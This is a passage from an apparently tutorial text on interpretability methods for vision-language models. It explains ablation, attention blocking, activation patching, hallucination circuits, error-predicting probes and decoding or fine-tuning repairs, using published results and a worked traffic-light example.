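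Removing the neighboring patches too makes a big difference, probably because attention in the vision encoder has already spread information about the object to them. If we removed only the lamp's own patches and still got "red", we couldn't conclude that the model had ignored the lamp.

The percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they seem to come from about 40 images, although the filtered dataset contained 4,318. LLaVA-Phi, the other model in this test, showed the same pattern.

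A positive result means that the model's answer depended on something in those tokens. It doesn't show what, because ablation removes the lamp's color, shape and position together. When the answer is wrong, a negative result is often more useful. If the model still answers "green" without the lamp's tokens and their neighbors, "green" must have another source, such as the text or another object.

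### Blocking attention over a window of layers

Attention blocking tests a route between positions and leaves the tokens themselves in place:

1. Choose a source and a target, such as the lamp's visual tokens and the question's tokens.
2. In about ten consecutive layers, set the mask value for every link from source to target to minus infinity.
3. Record how far the probability of the original answer falls.
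4. Slide the window through the decoder and repeat.

Good controls block the same number of links from other patches, or the same links at other depths. A positive result means that information passing directly from source to target in those layers affects the answer. (The attention boost used to check VELens did the reverse, strengthening such links.)

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), applied this to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question, with about 920 examples of each, ranging from choices such as "wood or metal?" to comparisons of two objects. If $p$ is the original probability of the answer and $p'$ the probability after blocking, they measured $(p'-p)/p$. These are the main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

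| Blocked route | Center of the nine-layer window | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picture to question | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Picture to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, depending on the question type |

The first fall came mostly from patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the second mostly from patches showing those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first mixes general scene information into the question, then adds details of the relevant objects, and finally passes the result to the last position.

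The order is more certain than the exact layers. A nine-layer window centered on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so it can't give a sharp boundary. Blocking also disturbs the attention that remains. If the blocked links had a total weight of $\beta$, the softmax rescales every other weight:

$$A_j \;\rightarrow\; \frac{A_j}{1-\beta}$$

If a question token normally gives 80% of its attention to the picture, blocking that attention gives everything else five times its usual weight. Some of the 60% fall may come from this extra weight. The same blocking did little harm in later layers, which is some evidence against this, but attention may be distributed differently there.

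Zhang and colleagues also found that cutting direct links from the picture to the last position made almost no difference for most question types. This seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues, who lowered accuracy by cutting such links for the object and its neighbors, though their largest drop came from cutting the links in all layers at once. Neo and colleagues also asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?", while half of Zhang and colleagues' question types offered the answer as an option. When "wood" is an option, the model may collect evidence for it at that word in the question, and so rely less on a direct route. The one question type with a slight direct flow was open.

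The models answered all of these questions correctly, so the results describe the normal route. A failed case has to be compared with that route.

### Patching the red light from a green one

Patching can test a single difference between two pictures. For the traffic light, we need a matched photograph that is identical except that the lamp is green:

1. Run the model on both photographs with the same question and save every hidden state.
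2. For each run, compute the margin $m$, which is the score of "red" minus the score of "green" at the pre-answer position.
3. Run the red photograph again, but after one layer replace the states at some positions with those from the green run.
4. Compute how much of the difference between the two runs this transfers:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{red}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{red}} - m_{\text{green}}}$$

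5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and then in the other direction, from red to green.

Suppose the margin is −1 for the red photograph and −5 for the green one, so the model answers "green" to both. Invented results for $E$ might look like this:

| Layer | Lamp's visual tokens and neighbors | Question tokens | Pre-answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
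| 20 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| 28 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

In this example, the evidence passes from the lamp to the question, then to the pre-answer position, and reaches the output, where the lamp's color moves the margin by 4 points. The model is still wrong because something else favors "green" by about 3 points regardless of the lamp's color. The leading candidate is the language prior.

If both margins were −5, there would be no difference to transfer, and this pair of photographs couldn't show where the color was lost. One could instead take a photograph of a similar red light that the model gets right, make a copy with the light turned green, and use that pair to find the route color information normally takes. Probes on the failed photograph can then show how far along that route the information gets.

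One control patches the same number of sky tokens. Another recolors a parked car instead of the lamp and patches the car's tokens. Neither should change the margin much. If neither does, a positive result in the main experiment means that the copied states contain the part of the difference between the photographs that affects the answer, given the rest of the run. Patching the pre-answer position in the last few layers is almost guaranteed to succeed, so success there is very weak evidence of where the error arose.

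Concept swaps with the Jacobian lens are a narrower kind of patching, and back-patching is patching between layers of a single picture's run.

### Components behind invented objects

Patching can also test the parts of a layer one at a time. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, did this in five models, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. The absent objects they asked about often appear alongside the ones shown.

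They ran each model normally, then added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. In the noisy run, they restored the normal output of a single attention or feed-forward part. Its effect is

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. Over 1,000 questions per model, 26 to 48 parts had clearly different effects depending on whether the model had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues call those with larger effects on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on errors the hallucination pathway. The grounding parts were mostly in the middle-to-late layers, and the hallucination parts were mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the decoder.

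To test these labels, they multiplied the outputs of the hallucination parts by 0.25 or 0.5. The last column of the table is our calculation and assumes equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, as in the set that the researchers used to choose these settings:

| Model | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 85% → 78% |
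| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 92% → 85% |

The models invented 40% to 76% fewer objects. Accuracy did not rise, and fell by at most 2 points, because they also missed more real objects. Llama-3.2 made 14 fewer errors per 100 absent objects but about 14 more per 100 present objects. A general shift toward answering "no" would produce the same result without the models using the picture any better.

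The researchers' controls show that the choice of parts matters. Scaling down the same number of random parts slightly increased invented objects in all three models tested. Removing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five. So the hallucination parts influence the balance between "yes" and "no", but we can't tell from this whether they are specifically responsible for invented objects.

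Liu and colleagues also report that whenever the model was wrong, the grounding parts pushed toward the wrong answer, and they suggest that the language prior had taken these parts over. The reported pattern follows partly from the method, because restoring states from a run that ended in a wrong "yes" should pull the noisy run toward "yes".

Suppressing the same parts helped less with questions about attributes, where only Llama-3.2 (23%) and InternVL3-8B (17%) made noticeably fewer errors. If a model gets the color of a traffic light wrong, repeating the search with color questions would be better than reusing these parts.

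### Probes and interventions on construction scenes

The missing control is to shift the threshold for answering "yes" and check whether that works as well as the intervention. Zhou included this control in the study of workers and excavators, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B often reported a hazard even when its internal states encoded that the worker was far away.

Zhou started by changing the pictures. Qwen reported a hazard in 76% of scenes where the worker was far from the excavator, but in only 11% of the same scenes with the worker erased. Adding a distant worker raised the score for "hazard" over "safe" by 1.48, and moving that worker close to the machine raised it by another 0.62. In InternVL3.5-8B, the same two changes raised it by 3.26 and 1.03. The presence of both a worker and an excavator therefore affected the score two to three times as much as the distance between them. This is strong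 evidence about the cause because every input was an ordinary-looking picture.

Locating the cause inside the model was harder. Of Qwen's 784 attention heads, 419 attended to the picture differently in near and far scenes. Removing the eight with the strongest differences shrank the gap between near and far scores by about 11%, while removing eight comparison heads from the same layers did not change it. But when Zhou swapped the heads' outputs between the near and far pictures, the selected heads had no more effect than the comparison heads (0.024 against 0.029). The selected heads contribute to the gap, but other parts of the model also carry information about distance.

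Swapping the entire state at the last position after layer 26 reversed the gap, so the information was already in that state by then. This result was close to inevitable because the decoder has only 28 layers.

Several apparent repairs did no better than raising the threshold for answering "hazard". Removing one group of heads raised the share of far scenes that Qwen correctly called safe by 15 percentage points, but Qwen also missed 10 points more of the real hazards. Raising the threshold had the same effect. Zhou also tried steering the last position's state away from "hazard", which beat the threshold only when a probe for distance decided which pictures to steer. Qwen then recognized 58% of far scenes as safe, compared with 36% for a threshold that caught the same share of hazards (78%). No version of the steering changed any of InternVL3.5's answers.

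That result shows that the encoded distance is good enough to improve the answers. It doesn't show where the model fails to use that distance, because any other reliable measure of distance could have controlled the steering too.

### Causal checks on feature labels

A feature's label needs the same kind of test. Because attention mixes information between patches, the patches where a feature is most active may not be the ones that cause its activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in a CLIP encoder back to the patches that contributed most to them. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but a frowning face together with spilled pills drove that activity.

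To check these traces, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the photograph one by one, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster when they added them in order of estimated contribution than in order of activation. They also checked 100 features per layer by hand, relying on personal judgment. Mismatches between the most active patches and the patches that caused the activation were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. The study compared patches within a photograph, so it doesn't show how often a whole set of top images would mislead.

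A "red traffic light" feature that is active at the lamp's position could be responding to brake lights lower in the frame. Recoloring only the lamp, and then only the brake lights, would show which of them the feature responds to.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, and we may learn little about ordinary errors from its response. Zhou replaced the words of the question with vectors of zeros. With the words for the worker and the excavator gone, Qwen reported a hazard in every far scene, which Zhou takes to be its default answer. Zeroing the same number of words in an added neutral sentence had little effect, so the zeros alone don't explain the result. The damage to the question still might, and a fairer test would be to rewrite it as a grammatical question that doesn't mention the worker.

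Patching can combine states from real runs in ways that no single run would produce. If we copy only the lamp's tokens from the green photograph, the neighboring tokens may still contain traces of red. The decoder would then receive conflicting evidence about the lamp's color.

Conversely, an intervention may change nothing because another part of the model carries the same information, as in the experiments with national flags. Liu and colleagues found much overlap of this kind. Restoring all the parts of a pathway together produced, on average, only 32% of the sum of their separate effects. In InternVL3-8B, halving the outputs of the grounding pathway barely changed accuracy (from 87% to 88%), but removing them reduced it to 51%. It therefore makes sense to remove suspected parts both individually and in groups, and to test whether copying a part's output into another run is enough to change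 the answer there.

The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score of "red" when the light is red, 3 when it is green, and 4 for an average photograph. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 5, replacing it with the average lowers it by 1, and patching in its output from the green photograph lowers it by 2. All three measurements are correct, but only the last compares red with green. Replacing the output with zero makes the head seem more important for telling the colors apart than it is, because the head adds 3 of its 5 points even when the light is green.

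## Using intermediate layers to detect and correct errors

Researchers used internal readings to sort and repair errors before today's vision-language models existed. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) displays which words and image regions matter for an answer, how they interact, and which neurons just before the output drive the prediction. In one test, ten people sorted the errors of two older question-answering models into three types: misperceiving the picture or the text, failing to connect the two, and predicting wrongly from input the model had processed correctly.

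Five people saw the displays and five didn't, with 20 examples per setting. On the two datasets, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.67 and 0.60 with the displays, and 0.05 and 0.14 without them. Nobody knew the true type of each error, so the higher agreement doesn't show that people identified the types correctly.

A debugging case from the same paper shows the difference. Three people examined LXMERT, a model that answers questions using an object detector's output. Of the five neurons most active on its errors, two consistently responded to questions about color. On questions where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer, LXMERT was right only 5.5% of the time, and these questions made up 8.8% of its errors. (The measure is harsh. A model that recognized half of all blue things, and was right half the time it answered "blue", would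 score 33%.)

The researchers then read the source code and found a bug in a public LXMERT repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The software swapped the red and blue channels before the picture reached the object detector, so orange things looked light blue. Liang and colleagues credit their displays with placing the error at the prediction stage, but it occurred in preprocessing. The neurons did correctly indicate that the problem involved color. It is worth checking the exact pixels the encoder receives before diagnosing a misread traffic light.

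### Confidence read from the visual tokens

Detection can be useful even without a repair, because a system can then decline to answer or ask for help. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, looked for objects that a model mentions but the image doesn't support. (This is not the Jiang team that combined attention heads.) They applied the logit lens to every visual token at every layer and kept the highest probability for the object's name $o$:

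$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p(o \mid h_i^l)$$

This measure, called the model's internal confidence in the object, tended to be higher for real objects than for invented ones in captions of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. It separated the two better than the probability the model gave the word when writing it, raising the AUC by 45% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 50% in InstructBLIP-7B. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the baseline was at most 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.67 for InstructBLIP, and some of this large gain reflects a weak baseline.

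These results come from older models, and the score seems less useful for locating objects in newer ones. Veikherman and colleagues later tested a similar confidence score on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, where it barely distinguished an object's patches from the others. One weakness is that the score takes a maximum, so a single accidental high value is enough to make an object look real. The score also ignores location, so a red car would raise the confidence in "red" even when the question is about the traffic light.

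### Predicting an error before the answer

Measuring internal confidence requires naming an object to check. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its answer would contain a hallucination, meaning something false or unsupported by the picture. They ran eight models on 10,000 picture-question pairs from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and its labels matched the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a 200-example sample.

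Each probe was a small neural network that read one vector: the average of the encoder's patches, the last visual token in the decoder, or the last question token. With decoder states from the final layer, the average AUCs were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.87. The last question token's results varied with depth:

| Model | Earliest layer tested | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
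| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The probe may partly recognize which kinds of question are hard, so its scores in the middle layers don't show that the decoder detects its own mistakes there. Average error rates ranged from about 6% to 47% between subject areas, so a probe that picked up only the subject area could rank many errors correctly without any information about the picture. Qwen's score of 0.86 at the earliest layer fits this explanation, as does the lower average of 0.71 on questions about relationships alone. A probe trained on the same questions with blank pictures would show how much of the score comes from the text.

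In models that process the picture before the question, the encoder and visual-token vectors contain nothing about the question, so a probe trained on them can only learn which pictures tend to cause errors. The lower scores for these vectors therefore don't show that the evidence was missing from them.

HALP's probe adds only 10–15 milliseconds, since the model has to process the picture and question anyway. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest using the score to withhold risky answers or send them to a stronger model. But even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 8 and flags 10% of the correct answers will raise 17 flags, 9 of them false.

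### Subtracting an object's direction

If a model describes a bicycle that isn't there, one possible repair is to remove "bicycle" from the visual tokens. Jiang and colleagues did this with a method they call ProjectAway. They ran the object's name through the decoder as text and took the hidden state $t$ of its last token at a chosen layer. Then they edited every visual token that pointed partly in the same direction:

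$$h_i' = h_i - \alpha\,\frac{h_i\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } h_i\cdot t > 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the component along $t$. If $h_i = (4, 3)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 3)$. The edit for LLaVA used $\alpha = 3.5$, which would give $(-10, 3)$, reversing the component and making it two and a half times as large.

When the researchers specified which objects to remove, one at a time, the edit eliminated 86% of invented objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of real ones. A real object flagged by mistake would therefore usually stay in the caption, so they could use internal confidence to choose the objects automatically, even though some of those chosen would be real.

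On 500 COCO photographs, this combined procedure produced about a quarter fewer invented objects than beam search, an ordinary way of choosing words. The number fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP. OPERA, the best alternative, penalizes certain attention patterns during decoding. It left 462 invented objects in LLaVA and 472 in InstructBLIP, so the combined procedure improved on it by only 4% and 11%. ProjectAway needs no training, but someone has to choose the layers and $\alpha$ for each model.

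Rajaram and colleagues found that directions taken from text steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random ones. This seems to conflict with the ProjectAway result, but the tasks were different. Rajaram and colleagues tried to turn one object into another, whereas ProjectAway only has to erase something that is weakly present. An equally large edit in a random direction would be a good control for any new model.

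For the traffic light, subtracting "green" could help if the visual tokens contain a false trace of green, but it would do little if "green" comes from the language prior at the text positions.

### Mixing in an earlier layer's scores

When the right answer leads in the middle layers and then loses, a repair can give the earlier layer some influence over the output. *MLLM can see? Dynamic Correction Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this approach. In its simplest form, mixing adds the scores from layer $l$ to those from the last layer $L$:

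$$s(w) = s_L(w) + \lambda\,s_l(w)$$

Correcting an error this way can take a lot of mixing, as in the invented model where "green" overtook "red". At layer 20, "red" had 61% and "green" 24%, so "red" led by 0.93 in score. At the last layer, "red" had 6% and "green" 91%, so "red" trailed by 2.72. To make "red" win, $\lambda$ must exceed 2.72 / 0.93, or about 2.9, which means layer 20 would count almost three times as much as the last layer. A large $\lambda$ risks spoiling answers that the later layers had improved, but a small one can reverse only close decisions.

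Mixing can't help if "red" never leads. If "red" appears too late, mixing does harm, because the earlier layers favor "green" even more strongly. With Zhou and colleagues' altered pictures, the true count led at some intermediate layer in about half or more of the failures, which gives a rough idea of how many errors mixing might correct. However, the ordinary unembedding matrix may read the count less well than their trained probes did.

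Dynamic Correction Decoding adds little computation, since the model has already computed the earlier state. The next part compares newer repairs but doesn't include this method, so we can't use that comparison to rank it against them.

### Removing a component shared with text

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) removes a fixed set of directions instead of one object at a time. The researchers take the vectors of many captions and find their top principal components, the directions along which those vectors vary most. These were nearly the same in several text collections. If $m$ is the average text vector and $k_1,\ldots,k_K$ are the top components, the repair changes each image vector $v$ to

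$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

POPE, one of the benchmarks, asks whether an object is in the picture. CHAIR counts invented objects in descriptions, and its recall score gives the share of real objects the model mentions. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 35.2 → 29.8 | 52.8 → 45.6 |
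| The same measure, best rival method | 30.6 | 46.4 |
| Recall of real objects | 67.1 → 67.5 | 77.9 → 75.1 |

The gain over the best rival is under one percentage point in both models. The Qwen result is stronger than this margin suggests, because SID, the best rival there, reduced recall to 58.5%. In LLaVA, the repaired model also mentioned fewer real objects, which probably explains some of the improvement. SID did better on one measure from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark (6.2% against 6.7%). The repair's main practical advantage is speed, since it needs only one run of the model and a small calculation.

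The paper's best evidence about the cause comes from photographs that show an object without the things that usually appear with it, such as a dining table without people, cups or bottles. On average, the repair more than halved how often the model hallucinated the missing objects. We would expect this if the removed directions carry part of the language prior.

The researchers also report that removing the components made objects easier for linear probes to detect, and describe this as unmasking visual details. The edit can't have added information, because any weighted sum of the edited vector equals some weighted sum of the original plus a constant. A linear probe could therefore in principle have done equally well before the edit. The probes used regularization, which penalizes large weights, and the edit probably made the same evidence easier to learn under that penalty. The decoder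 may benefit in a similar way.

The team also applied the edit during fine-tuning, removing two components while training only the connector. This raised scores on two captioning benchmarks by 1.7 to 3.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training patches to decode to the right words

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tune both the connector and the decoder, so that the logit lens returns "cat" at a cat's patches and not elsewhere. Let $B$ be the visual tokens inside a box drawn around the object, $\bar B$ all the others, and $w$ the object's name. The extra training loss is

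$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}-\log p(w\mid h_i^L) \;+\; \frac{1}{|\bar B|}\sum_{i\in\bar B}-\log\big(1-p(w\mid h_i^L)\big)$$

The first term raises the word's probability inside the box, and the second lowers it outside. Training adds half of this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next word. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the lens loss |
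|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| POPE, Qwen trained on a different task | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2), Qwen | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| General questions (GQA), Qwen | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

The large POPE gains came after training on about 160,000 questions in POPE's format. When Qwen was trained instead to locate objects from descriptions, its POPE accuracy was only 1.1 points above the original model's. The lens loss also helped LLaVA point to objects from categories absent from training, reducing its median error from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels.

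The confidence maps improved much more than the answers to general questions did. Training on POPE-style questions with the lens loss roughly tripled the ratio of an object's confidence inside its box to its confidence over the whole picture. Accuracy is unlikely to improve as much, because the loss acts on visual tokens after the last layer, where they can no longer influence the answer. Any benefit to the answers has to come from the changes that training makes to earlier layers.

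Unlike the training-free repairs, this one requires fine-tuning and labeled boxes. For the traffic light, it would also need color labels, since learning to decode "light" at the lamp's position doesn't teach the model to output "red".

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

If the encoder produces identical vectors for a red light and a green one, every later calculation will also be identical. A different decoding method can then change the model's guess, but it can't recover the color.

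In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied objects that are rare in training data, including a bollard that LLaVA-1.5-7B called a traffic light. Their method uses features from a separate vision model to learn a vector for each type of object. A small adapter network uses these vectors to refine LLaVA's visual tokens without changing LLaVA itself. The prompt also lists the three most likely objects.

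On CODA-LM, a set of questions about unusual driving scenes, GPT scored the answers out of 100:

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 46.5 |
| Combining attention heads, without training | 46.7 |
| ControlMLLM++, another method without training | 47.0 |
| Object names added to the prompt | 55.8 |
| Visual tokens refined | 70.2 |
| Both | 72.8 |

New visual information seems to help far more than rearranging what the model already had. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the adapter learned from 10,727 question-answer pairs in the same dataset and the training-free methods had no examples. LLaVA may also have encoded the bollard without connecting it to its name, as with dog breeds. The gain from adding names to the prompt suggests this was part of the problem. The full method added 7.5 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started from 67.9, so a model that already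 does better has less to gain.

The table gives a reasonable first choice for each diagnosis, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections:

| What the tests find | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The encoder receives altered colors or a badly resized picture | Correct the preprocessing |
| The encoder's output lacks the evidence | More pixels, a better encoder or features from another vision model |
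| The visual tokens have the evidence, but it doesn't reach the pre-answer position | Boosting attention to the object, as in the VELens test, or fine-tuning |
| The right answer leads in the middle layers and then loses | Mixing in earlier scores or suppressing the parts that favor the wrong answer |
| The right answer appears too late | Back-patching |
| The model names an absent object, with a weak trace in the visual tokens | Subtracting the object's direction |
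| The model adds objects that usually occur together | Removing the component shared with text |

### What to measure before and after a repair

The basic measurement is a count of corrected and broken answers on questions that played no part in choosing the repair. If a fraction $e$ of the original answers are wrong, and the repair corrects a fraction $f$ of those but breaks a fraction $b$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

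$$\Delta = f\,e - b\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a repair corrects 25% of errors and breaks 5% of correct answers, which are roughly the rates for the VELens attention boost. Out of 1,000 questions with 200 errors, it fixes 50 answers and breaks 40. With only 100 errors, it fixes 25 and breaks 45, so accuracy falls. The repair breaks even at an error rate of about 17%.

A detector can improve this balance. If it flags 80% of the 200 errors and 10% of the correct answers, and the repair works equally well on flagged cases, repairing only the flagged answers fixes 40 and breaks 4. Detection also helped in Zhou's construction scenes, where steering beat a simple change of threshold only when a probe chose which pictures to steer.

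Accuracy alone can hide how a correction changes a model's behavior. For yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, a comparison of results before and after the correction should count false "yes" answers separately from missed objects. It should also include a version where only the threshold for answering "yes" is changed. For descriptions, the comparison should include recall and length, because a model can avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer of them. Running the same questions with a blank image shows whether a gain depends on the image's content. General benchmarks and response times can show whether the correction makes the model worse at other tasks or slower.

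Repeating the original diagnosis on the corrected cases also helps. If the problem was that "green" overtook "red" after layer 20, the new curves should show "red" staying above "green", unless the repair acts only on the final scores. After training with the lens loss, however, a clear logit lens map is no longer independent evidence, because training optimized that reading directly. A separate probe, or patching the lamp from red to green, would better test whether the model now uses the color.
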